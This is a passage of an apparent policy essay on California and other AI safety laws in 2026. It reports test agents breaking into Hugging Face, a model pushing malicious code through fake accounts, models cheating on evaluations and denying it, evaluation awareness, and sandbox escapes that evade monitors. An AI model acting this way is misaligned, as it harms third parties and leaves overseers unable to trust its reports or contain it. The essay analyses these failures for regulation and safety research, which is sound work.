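OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office, as noted in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. In the United States, the public learned what happened from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside researchers OpenAI allowed to investigate.

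Those researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, and OpenAI set the limits of their work. It let them examine 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular behavior in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Calvin told Mission Local that the report was good but barely touched on OpenAI's failures as an organization.

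The limits excluded much of what a regulator would want to know. Researchers could describe what the agents had done, but they could not determine whether managers had ignored warnings, of which there may have been several. In an August 3 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 15 state attorneys general cited a Reuters report that an agent had earlier left notes explaining how other agents could escape the company's constraints (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Reuters had also reported that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

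None of the 15 came from California, New York or Illinois, the three states with laws requiring frontier developers to report safety incidents. They relied on ordinary consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told OpenAI to preserve its records or risk penalties in any later lawsuit. They also asked OpenAI to stop running such tests until it showed that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way".

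This request puts the burden of proof on the developer, as some supporters of SB 1047 had wanted. But developers find out that a model is dangerous by testing its hacking ability, so a company that stopped these tests and kept improving its models would know less about the risk. The attorneys general had a stronger case for requesting proof that OpenAI could contain its tests, since that is easier to check than whether a model is safe.

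California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation. According to Mission Local, members of Congress also demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success.

### OpenAI asks California for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI's global affairs team called on California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". It described such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls. In 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept federal or European commitments in place of state rules. Engadget dates the company's opposition to SB 53 to 2024, before the bill existed.

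The proposal goes beyond disclosure because it would require developers to monitor and secure their models, whether or not they had promised to. It also closely fits the Hugging Face incident. A duty to look for intrusions into other companies' systems does not depend on an estimate of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's request therefore weakens the claim that the science is too immature for any substantive duty, at least for monitoring and containment.

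OpenAI also had its own reasons to ask for more regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had already made its testing more secure at "great cost", with delays to its research. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, warned that similar requirements could become a "moat" that protects large developers from smaller rivals, though he thought the protections might be necessary. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying new duties only to large developers, as SB 53 already does with its heaviest requirements, but this would exempt small companies that can also run dangerous tests.

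### Whether the veto was a mistake

Wiener, who was running for Congress, changed his view of SB 53 during the summer. In July, he told KQED that he still considered the law strong, though he expected to do more. By September, he believed that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and said that the critics who had called the risks it addressed science fiction "were wrong". Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, called Newsom's veto of the bill a mistake and argued that governments should plan for attacks before they happen.

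Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had signed the August 2024 letter to Newsom, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna preferred federal regulation and wanted an AI safety institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident. Most of the letter's other signatories did not respond or declined to comment. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53 and that the law was designed to change as threats evolved.

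Khanna's answer is about which government should act, and it would apply even if safety tests were excellent. But two years after the letter, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so preferring federal rules had in practice meant leaving regulation to the states.

In their 2024 letters, opponents had called the risks hypothetical and safety methods immature. The summer's events made the first claim hard to maintain for autonomous hacking, though nothing close to mass casualties had occurred. The claim about safety methods held up better, because a leading developer had been unable to contain a test it was running to measure danger.

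Wiener and Bores now argued that developers should slow down because safety science is immature, the same premise Lofgren had used in 2024 to argue that the legislature should wait. On September 3, they and Daniel Didech, who wrote Illinois's AI safety law, called on companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with outside bodies verifying the agreement. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes their warning that essential systems are at risk if researchers "cannot reliably prevent their models from going rogue".

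### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener's claim about the incident is partly right. SB 1047's final list of reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both descriptions fit the attack, because OpenAI had asked its agents to solve hacking exercises, not to attack another company, and its controls had failed to contain them. The bill did not require deception or bodily injury, and it did not exclude incidents during evaluations.

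But under SB 1047 an event still counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. This condition resembles the one in SB 53 that Arnold and Llerena thought the incident would struggle to meet. An official who considered the attack too remote from a catastrophe under SB 53 could have decided the same under SB 1047. A report would have been more likely under SB 1047, but not certain.

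The bill's other provisions would have helped to varying degrees:

- The ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI could have claimed this exemption for its hacking test, although the state might have replied that a test without secure containment was not reasonable.
- OpenAI would have needed the ability to shut its models down. That is of little use while a company does not know that its agents have escaped.
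- An independent auditor might have noticed weak containment or disconnected monitoring, but might not have finished the first annual audit by July.
- The attorney general could have sought a fine if a violation of the bill had damaged Hugging Face's property.

The audit is the strongest argument for SB 1047, since an auditor could have examined OpenAI's testing without waiting for an incident. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That may be true, but nobody can show that an auditor would have found the weakness that let the agents out.

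### Thresholds, and what happens after a report

Arnold and Llerena blame the thresholds for the failure, not incident reporting itself. They argue that a company often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk to the public until someone has investigated it. A law that requires a report only once these facts are known has the order backwards, since the report is meant to start the investigation. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* had similarly complained that developers need not report the specifics of a danger until it has caused harm, which leaves employees to raise the alarm.

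Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that change what people know about the risks, including unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. They also want rules to focus more on unreleased models, which may be more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. They think legislators can reasonably cover many more events, since the state laws require only short reports.

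The risk raised in the California Report, that broad reporting would bury the important cases, seems small here. Only a handful of these intrusions had become public by early September, so reports of them would hardly have overwhelmed the state. If companies had kept many more private, the state had even more reason to ask for reports.

A more serious objection is that requiring companies to report what they find may discourage them from looking. Arnold and Llerena accept this and suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by testing less. They would also let companies submit some information periodically, or in anonymized and combined form. Neither measure requires a settled way to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, but someone would still have to decide what a minimum assessment includes.

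Lower thresholds would have solved only part of the problem, because existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. Mackenzie Arnold has also called for mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate, at an event described by LawAI. With a lower threshold alone, OpenAI would have had to tell California that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, but the state could still have lacked the records to establish what the company had known in May.

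## What tests and safeguards can show by late 2026

Anthropic had expected detailed rules for AI to make sense no earlier than August 2026. That summer, leading developers failed to contain their own tests. By late 2026, researchers could measure far more of models' capabilities than when California debated SB 1047. They had more trouble establishing how models behave outside tests, partly because models had become better at recognizing when they were being tested.

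### What a model can do

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's difficulty by the time they need. It then runs each model six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the professionals needed.

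In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR needed the new tasks because, as it wrote in January, its test suite had relatively few tasks left that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

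An interval that wide matters if a legal duty depends on the number. A regulator could have shown with some confidence that Opus 4.6 exceeded a legal threshold of 4 hours, but could not have used the same test to determine whether it exceeded one of 24 hours. At the doubling rate METR found in November, the interval covers about 13 months of progress.

Analysts can also get different horizons from the same data. METR (2026) reports that fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. In a LessWrong reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the humans' failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 models, that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking them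 two minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. The trajectory analysis that Newsom wanted when he vetoed SB 1047 now exists, at least for software tasks. It can help a legislature decide how soon a law is needed, though it is too imprecise to show that one company's model has crossed a threshold.

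A 50% success rate is also an odd standard for judging danger, because an attacker can try again. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each mixed task, someone who ran it five times on every task would get about two-thirds of all the tasks done. METR doesn't report horizons at 99% reliability, because that would take many more tasks and the results would depend heavily on any faulty tasks.

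Models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Automatically scored tests therefore provide better evidence about skills like hacking, where a program can check whether an attack worked, than about planning and carrying out a biological attack, where the main laboratory trial was inconclusive.

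Cheating causes an error in the other direction, because a score that includes undetected cheating overstates the skill the test was meant to measure, although the cheating may itself reveal a dangerous skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, examined five frontier models on cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing infrastructure. AISI treats the cheating rates it detected as lower bounds, since its monitor may have missed some attempts.

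These results could support a finding that a model has a particular ability, which is enough to trigger a duty to add safeguards or to show that a company ignored a warning. They rarely show that a model lacks an ability. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

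### What a model tends to do

A capable model is much less dangerous if it reliably stays within its instructions. SB 1047 covered damage that a model caused by acting on its own, so developers would have needed evidence about how a model behaves as well as what it can do.

A UK AISI test accidentally affected real people and organizations in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting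 it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that nobody came to harm.

The behavior occurred in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate in that exercise could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. Even the low end of that range is too high to call the behavior a rare accident. But the exercise doesn't measure the rate among ordinary customers, who set different tasks and use models with their safeguards on.

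Researchers at the institute then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to find out why the model had acted this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

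Anthropic had reported a related pattern in its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The incidents occurred in four evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

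SB 53's category for dangerous behavior without injury requires deception, but a model can break into a stranger's systems through recklessness alone. A duty of care would fit the evidence better. The instructions were false, which partly excuses the model's mistake but not the company's failure to check the connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

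### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Models can recognize a test from inconsistencies in its data or in the replies of its simulated tools.

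In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A rate that high leaves very little evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't consider that possibility. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tests and the model raises the possibility in 96. If it behaves well in the other four, its failure rate in such cases could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The evaluator would need about 7,500 tests to collect 300 such cases, which, if the model behaved well in all of them, would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

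The calculation may be too harsh, because a model can mention that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. It may also be too generous, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

Models' awareness of being tested makes it hard to interpret what would otherwise be the year's most encouraging results. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.

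Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in tests based on the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and the models' awareness that they were being evaluated, which could both be true. The rate of misbehavior fell more than twelvefold, which is good evidence that something changed but weaker evidence of how far the rate fell among models doing real work.

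Suspecting a test does not always improve a model's behavior. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had concluded that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning shows that it believed it was in a simulation. A law could likewise count bad results against a developer even if the model suspected a test, and give good results less weight in that case. Companies would object that this counts failures more readily than successes, but they could earn more credit for good results by building more realistic tests.

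### How well safeguards work

The evidence on refusal training and filters has improved since 2024, when UK AISI found every model it tested highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. The institute has since tested more than 30 frontier systems for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Between model generations, the time its researchers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get past every system's protections, and the strength of those protections varied between companies.

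The number of hours experts need to break a company's filters is useful to a court applying reasonable care, because the court can compare it with the figures for competitors' filters. A company whose filters failed in minutes when others lasted for hours would have trouble defending them. The measure cannot support a finding that the filters will hold, since several hours is little time for a determined attacker.

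Monitoring is a second line of defense, in which a developer uses one AI system to review another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI researchers, reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

One of those properties is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The researchers gave models mathematics problems and prevented them from showing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can therefore miss much more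 than it could before.

In another experiment, the researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that the institute identified only by the code name DERWENT. The Mythos figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in the least protected sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs there.

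Monitoring was still useful. The monitor caught almost every escape attempt that required the most complicated actions, so a better sandbox made the same monitor more effective. The institute tested a pre-release version without its safeguards and told the models to escape, so the experiment shows how well they could escape, not how often they would try without being told to. It supports a legal finding that a monitor and a weak sandbox are inadequate protection for a model this capable. A regulator could require stronger containment on that basis without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

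Developers also need to find failures after they happen. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber evaluations and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that also involved internet access but that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, notes that the evaluations had run without the safeguards that come with released products.

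A search on that scale shows that a large developer can investigate its own records thoroughly, though the seven-month delay shows that Anthropic was not doing so routinely. Because at least one company has already kept and searched such records, a duty to do so would be hard to oppose on the ground that the methods do not exist.

### Automated research

AI has also begun to speed up work on mitigations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic and reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

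This is progress on the second half of the immaturity argument, the lack of good safeguards. It helps less with the first half, because the agents could work on these failures only after someone had found a way to measure them. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If both results hold for larger models, safeguards may improve quickly against problems that researchers can already score, leaving those they can't score as the main danger.

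Researchers are still finding new problems of that kind. In high-stakes simulations, Anthropic and its collaborators recorded four more failures in frontier models acting as agents, including secretly changing code and helping users commit fraud. Simulations like these can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

### Outside assessments

By late 2026, outside organizations had carried out several demanding assessments of the kind that California's legislators had considered immature in 2025. The assessors' difficulties were mostly with access and security.

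METR reviewed an early report in which Anthropic assessed the risk from its own models. METR had access to evidence that Anthropic did not publish. It endorsed Anthropic's estimate of the risk level but doubted some of the argument and evidence behind it. An auditor working under a statute could give the same kind of qualified opinion.

In November 2026 METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Newsroom America summarizes the result as saying that AI may have doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose which of its findings depended on redacted evidence,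 but readers could not check the reasoning behind them.

Better science would solve only part of that problem. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. A law could still give a regulator the right to see the evidence in confidence, just as tax and drug authorities can see other companies' secrets.

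Voluntary access can also end without notice. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The omission was unrelated to whether the institute's tests worked. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release.

A law requiring outside testing would have to make sure that the testers are secure. After its July incident, UK AISI stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of evaluations, and a review of how the institute designs them. By October 1 the institute was able to resume most of its testing. Two months is a short time to repair a serious weakness, although the institute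 had help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and still had work to do.

### When the test is inconclusive

Developers have to make decisions on weak evidence, and some apply stronger safeguards when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 because the wide range of tests described in its *System Card* (2025) could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. OpenAI later took the same approach to GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability.

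The rule closely resembles the exemption in SB 1047's original text, which critics attacked as impossible to meet. Anthropic could not meet its own version of that standard for Opus 4 but still released the model with additional protection.

Suppose 100 models are due for release and 20 of them have a dangerous ability. Tests identify 16 of the 20 and are inconclusive for the other 4. Of the 80 harmless models, tests clear 40 and are inconclusive for the other 40. If the law requires safeguards only after a positive result, 4 dangerous models are released without them. If it requires safeguards unless the developer has ruled out the danger, all 20 dangerous models have them, but so do 40 harmless ones. The second rule is better if leaving a dangerous model without safeguards does more than ten times as much harm as adding them to a harmless one.

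If the tests became useless, every result would be inconclusive, and the precautionary rule would put safeguards on all 100 models, 80 of them harmless and 20 dangerous. The rule would then be worthwhile if leaving a dangerous model without safeguards did more than four times as much harm as putting them on a harmless one. That is lower than the earlier ratio of ten, so in this example worse tests strengthen the case for the rule. The example assumes that the safeguards work perfectly. If they stop only half the harm, the ratios double to twenty and eight.

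A legislature could adopt the rule if it defined the dangerous ability, the evidence that rules it out and the safeguards that apply otherwise. The safeguards are the easiest to specify. An inspector can check whether a company restricts access to its model weights, runs a filter and monitors its agents. The evidence that rules out danger is harder to define, and a company should not be the only judge of that evidence for its own product. The pressure that Holden Karnofsky described inside Anthropic would be at least as strong if a legal exemption depended on the judgment.

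The rule has significant drawbacks. Claude Fable 5 refused ordinary medical questions, and if its biology filter caused those refusals, the rule would put the same kind of burden on harmless models. A fixed list of safeguards could also become outdated, which was Anthropic's original worry. And if no developer can ever rule out the danger, the test no longer distinguishes between models, and lawmakers might as well require the safeguards for every frontier model. But the rule would give companies that want to avoid the burden a strong reason to develop better tests, whereas a rule that applies only after danger is proven gives them a reason not to look for it.

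The rule also does not cover cases where the safeguards are too weak. Anthropic could choose stronger safeguards for Opus 4 because it believed they would reduce the risk enough. If AISI's results on monitoring reflect a trend in models, a developer may eventually have an inconclusive test and no safeguard it can trust. Precaution would then mean withholding the model, and a law would have to specify whether it required this.

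### The methods SB 1047 assumed

SB 1047 assumed that certain methods existed, including some way to predict how a model would act on its own. The table shows how far those methods had developed by late 2026.

| Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Threat models | Exist for biology and hacking, though developers still revise them |
| Capability tests | Exist for software and hacking tasks with checkable answers; exist in part for laboratory work and judgment |
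| Drawing out full ability | Exists in part; cheating and deliberate underperformance have made it harder |
| Anticipating later modifications | Little developed |
| Measuring safeguards | Exists in part, mostly as comparisons between systems |
| Predicting a model's own behavior | Has become harder as models recognize tests |

Threat models have improved partly through outside criticism. Anthropic wrote that the review of its early risk report had led it to revise its threat models substantially. That is a good sign for the science, but a law that fixed a threat model in advance would have made such a revision awkward.

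Testers have also developed a routine for drawing out a model's abilities. METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks to choose suitable tools and fix avoidable problems, then runs the full test. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A developer can fit that in before a release, and a law could require it. But METR measures a model with a particular set of tools at a particular time, and users may later find better tools.

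For companies that publish their models' weights, the largest gap in safeguards is still that others can modify a model after release. These companies' only strong argument for safety remains that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and that argument gets harder to make each time METR records another doubling in the length of tasks that models can complete.

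## Autumn 2026: binding standards return

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to study how California could hold AI developers to stricter rules. In November the agencies recommended binding safety standards, outside testing and giving the state power to shut down dangerous models. These were still proposals in early December. California had also just enacted two laws on the outside bodies that check AI companies, and six companies had made voluntary promises to the White House.

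| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California order N-9-26 | In force, but binds only state agencies | Sets deadlines and called for the recommendations |
| California's November recommendations | Proposed | Would set safety standards and require independent testing |
| SB 813 (California) | Enacted; voluntary for developers | Lets the state certify verification bodies |
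| AB 1405 (California) | Enacted; applies to auditors | Creates a registry and rules of conduct for AI auditors |
| Illinois's frontier law | Enacted | Follows the model of SB 53, including incident reports |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Commits six companies to safety teams and outside auditors |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Enacted and in force | Requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks |
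| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Gives developers one way to comply with those duties |

### What Newsom asked

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to assess at least four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent verification organizations, outside bodies with the expertise to review models for safety risks, inside the labs of all large frontier developers for periodic audits and evaluations
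- having such organizations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must already produce
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works
- widening the list of reportable incidents to cover the loss-of-control events of that summer.

The agency had to address each proposal's "technical feasibility and potential efficacy". When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wanted a scientific analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, which experts could debate indefinitely. Whether an outside body can check a shutdown mechanism is a much narrower question. This time he gave the agency 59 days to answer, whereas his previous expert group had taken almost nine months.

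Some of the order's ideas, including the kill switch, came from the bill Newsom had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Kuang attributes the change to growing public alarm and describes Newsom as a likely presidential contender in 2028, so politics may have influenced him as well as evidence. The order cites AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. This evidence addresses the doubts people had in 2024 about the danger of AI more fully than it addresses doubts about safety methods.

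### The November recommendations

Four outside experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and legal design at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. The main proposals are in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

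The first is that the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each company write its own. This would reverse the central choice of SB 53. Officials would have to identify some practices that every developer should follow, which they can plausibly do for keeping records, securing model weights and isolating dangerous tests. A maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe is much less plausible as a standard, because nobody can yet measure that probability. Since a baseline is only a minimum, the state could start with the practices it understands and add others later.

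The September order's second proposal would instead let a verification organization decide which standards were adequate for checking a company's documents. The standards could then change as quickly as the verifiers' knowledge, but competing verifiers might settle on different ones, and a company could pick the most lenient. A state baseline limits that problem but takes longer to revise. California could combine the two by fixing the minimum in law and leaving the testing methods to verifiers.

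Companies would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A single check before release would have missed the intrusions of summer 2026, which happened during companies' own tests. Repeated testing also allows for some uncertainty, because a tester who misses a problem in March may find it in June. But it gives outside testers access to unreleased models, so the state would have to regulate their security too. A UK government test had harmed the interests of third parties that same summer.

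The recommendation on incident reports needs the least new science. But a longer list of incidents might not help much if lawmakers kept SB 53's condition about increased catastrophic risk.

### Emergency shutdown

Developers would need a verified plan for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 had required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the state would have needed a court order to force a shutdown.

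Checking the mechanism is fairly simple. A verifier can order an unannounced drill, time how long the developer takes to stop every running copy, and look for copies that kept going. The test needs no theory of how models behave. It assumes that the developer controls all the copies, so it is of little use for stolen models or models whose weights anyone can download.

Deciding when to use the power is harder, but a short shutdown can be reasonable on weak evidence. Suppose turning a model off for a day costs its developer and users $100 million, and officials fear the model is about to cause $10 billion of damage. If the shutdown would prevent that damage, it is worthwhile when the chance of the damage is above 1%. A year-long shutdown would cost $36.5 billion, so on these figures it would not be justified even if the damage were certain. An emergency power therefore works best under uncertainty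 if its orders expire quickly unless officials find stronger evidence.

Anthropic, the most careful critic of SB 1047's early enforcement provisions, accepted in 2024 that the state should be able to act against an imminent catastrophe. But officials can only act on an emergency they know about. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone at OpenAI had connected the attack to the company's own test, and a shutdown power would have been useless until someone made that connection. *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), a CalMatters opinion article published in the Santa Monica Daily Press, argues more broadly that California will need more than a kill switch to keep AI under control.

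### A cap on recursive self-improvement

The recommendation that relies most heavily on the science is a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The governor's office describes this as a model designing its own successor without human input. The worry is that such models could improve faster than people could understand or control them.

A cap has to limit something measurable. "Without human input" is a poor criterion, since a company could keep one employee to approve each step and argue that the definition no longer applied. Officials could more easily count the computing power that AI agents use for research, or the number of experiments that start without a person's approval. These figures would show how much work the company had handed over to AI agents, but not how much faster its models were improving, which was still very uncertain when METR investigated Anthropic in October.

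Supporters describe the proposal differently. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), while the governor's office wrote of a "power to cap". A ban would require the legislature to define the forbidden activity now, whereas a power would let officials wait for better measurements before setting a limit, or tighten one in stages.

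That flexibility revives Anthropic's 2024 warning that a regulator with a broad mandate in an unsettled field might act on its own opinions. A power to limit a whole line of research is broader than anything in SB 1047, so lawmakers have more reason to specify what evidence officials need to impose a cap, how long it lasts and how a company can appeal. They could also start with the transparency about automated research that the governor's office wants, which would give officials the figures they need to set a cap.

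### California's new verifiers and auditors

Newsom had signed two laws on outside checking before he issued the order. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, which sets up a state system for certifying independent verification organizations that can review models and recommend ways to reduce the risks they find. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the system as voluntary and names its sponsor as Fathom, a nonprofit that advocates for AI policy.

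SB 813 assumes little about the science. The state has to recognize competent and independent experts, but it doesn't have to know the right test for each danger. The law fixes the verifiers' qualifications but leaves their methods open, so they can adapt if methods change. This partly answers the fear of locking in bad practice.

A voluntary system is weak because developers with the most to hide can stay out. A developer might join to reassure customers, insurers or a court. If nearly all its competitors joined, staying out would look suspicious, but if only one or two did, the public could infer very little from its absence. Verifiers can also only make recommendations, so a developer could presumably ignore advice it disliked unless another law or a contract required it to comply.

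AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors who assess whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These problems are familiar from accounting, and officials can work on them without solving any problem in AI safety. For example, a rule that an auditor may not own shares in its client is equally useful whether the auditor's tests are good or poor, since it makes the auditor's opinion more honest without making it better informed.

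Under the order, the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and complete the first stage of the auditor law by December 1, 2027. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, expects the state to certify verifiers by 2028. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on the recommendations after taking office in January, and the auditing group AVERI has urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers before then. If the legislature made independent testing mandatory at once, the requirement could take effect before the state had certified anyone to do the testing. Lawmakers could avoid this by accepting provisional verifiers or by delaying the testing requirement but not the rules on shutdown and incident reports.

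### Illinois and the White House

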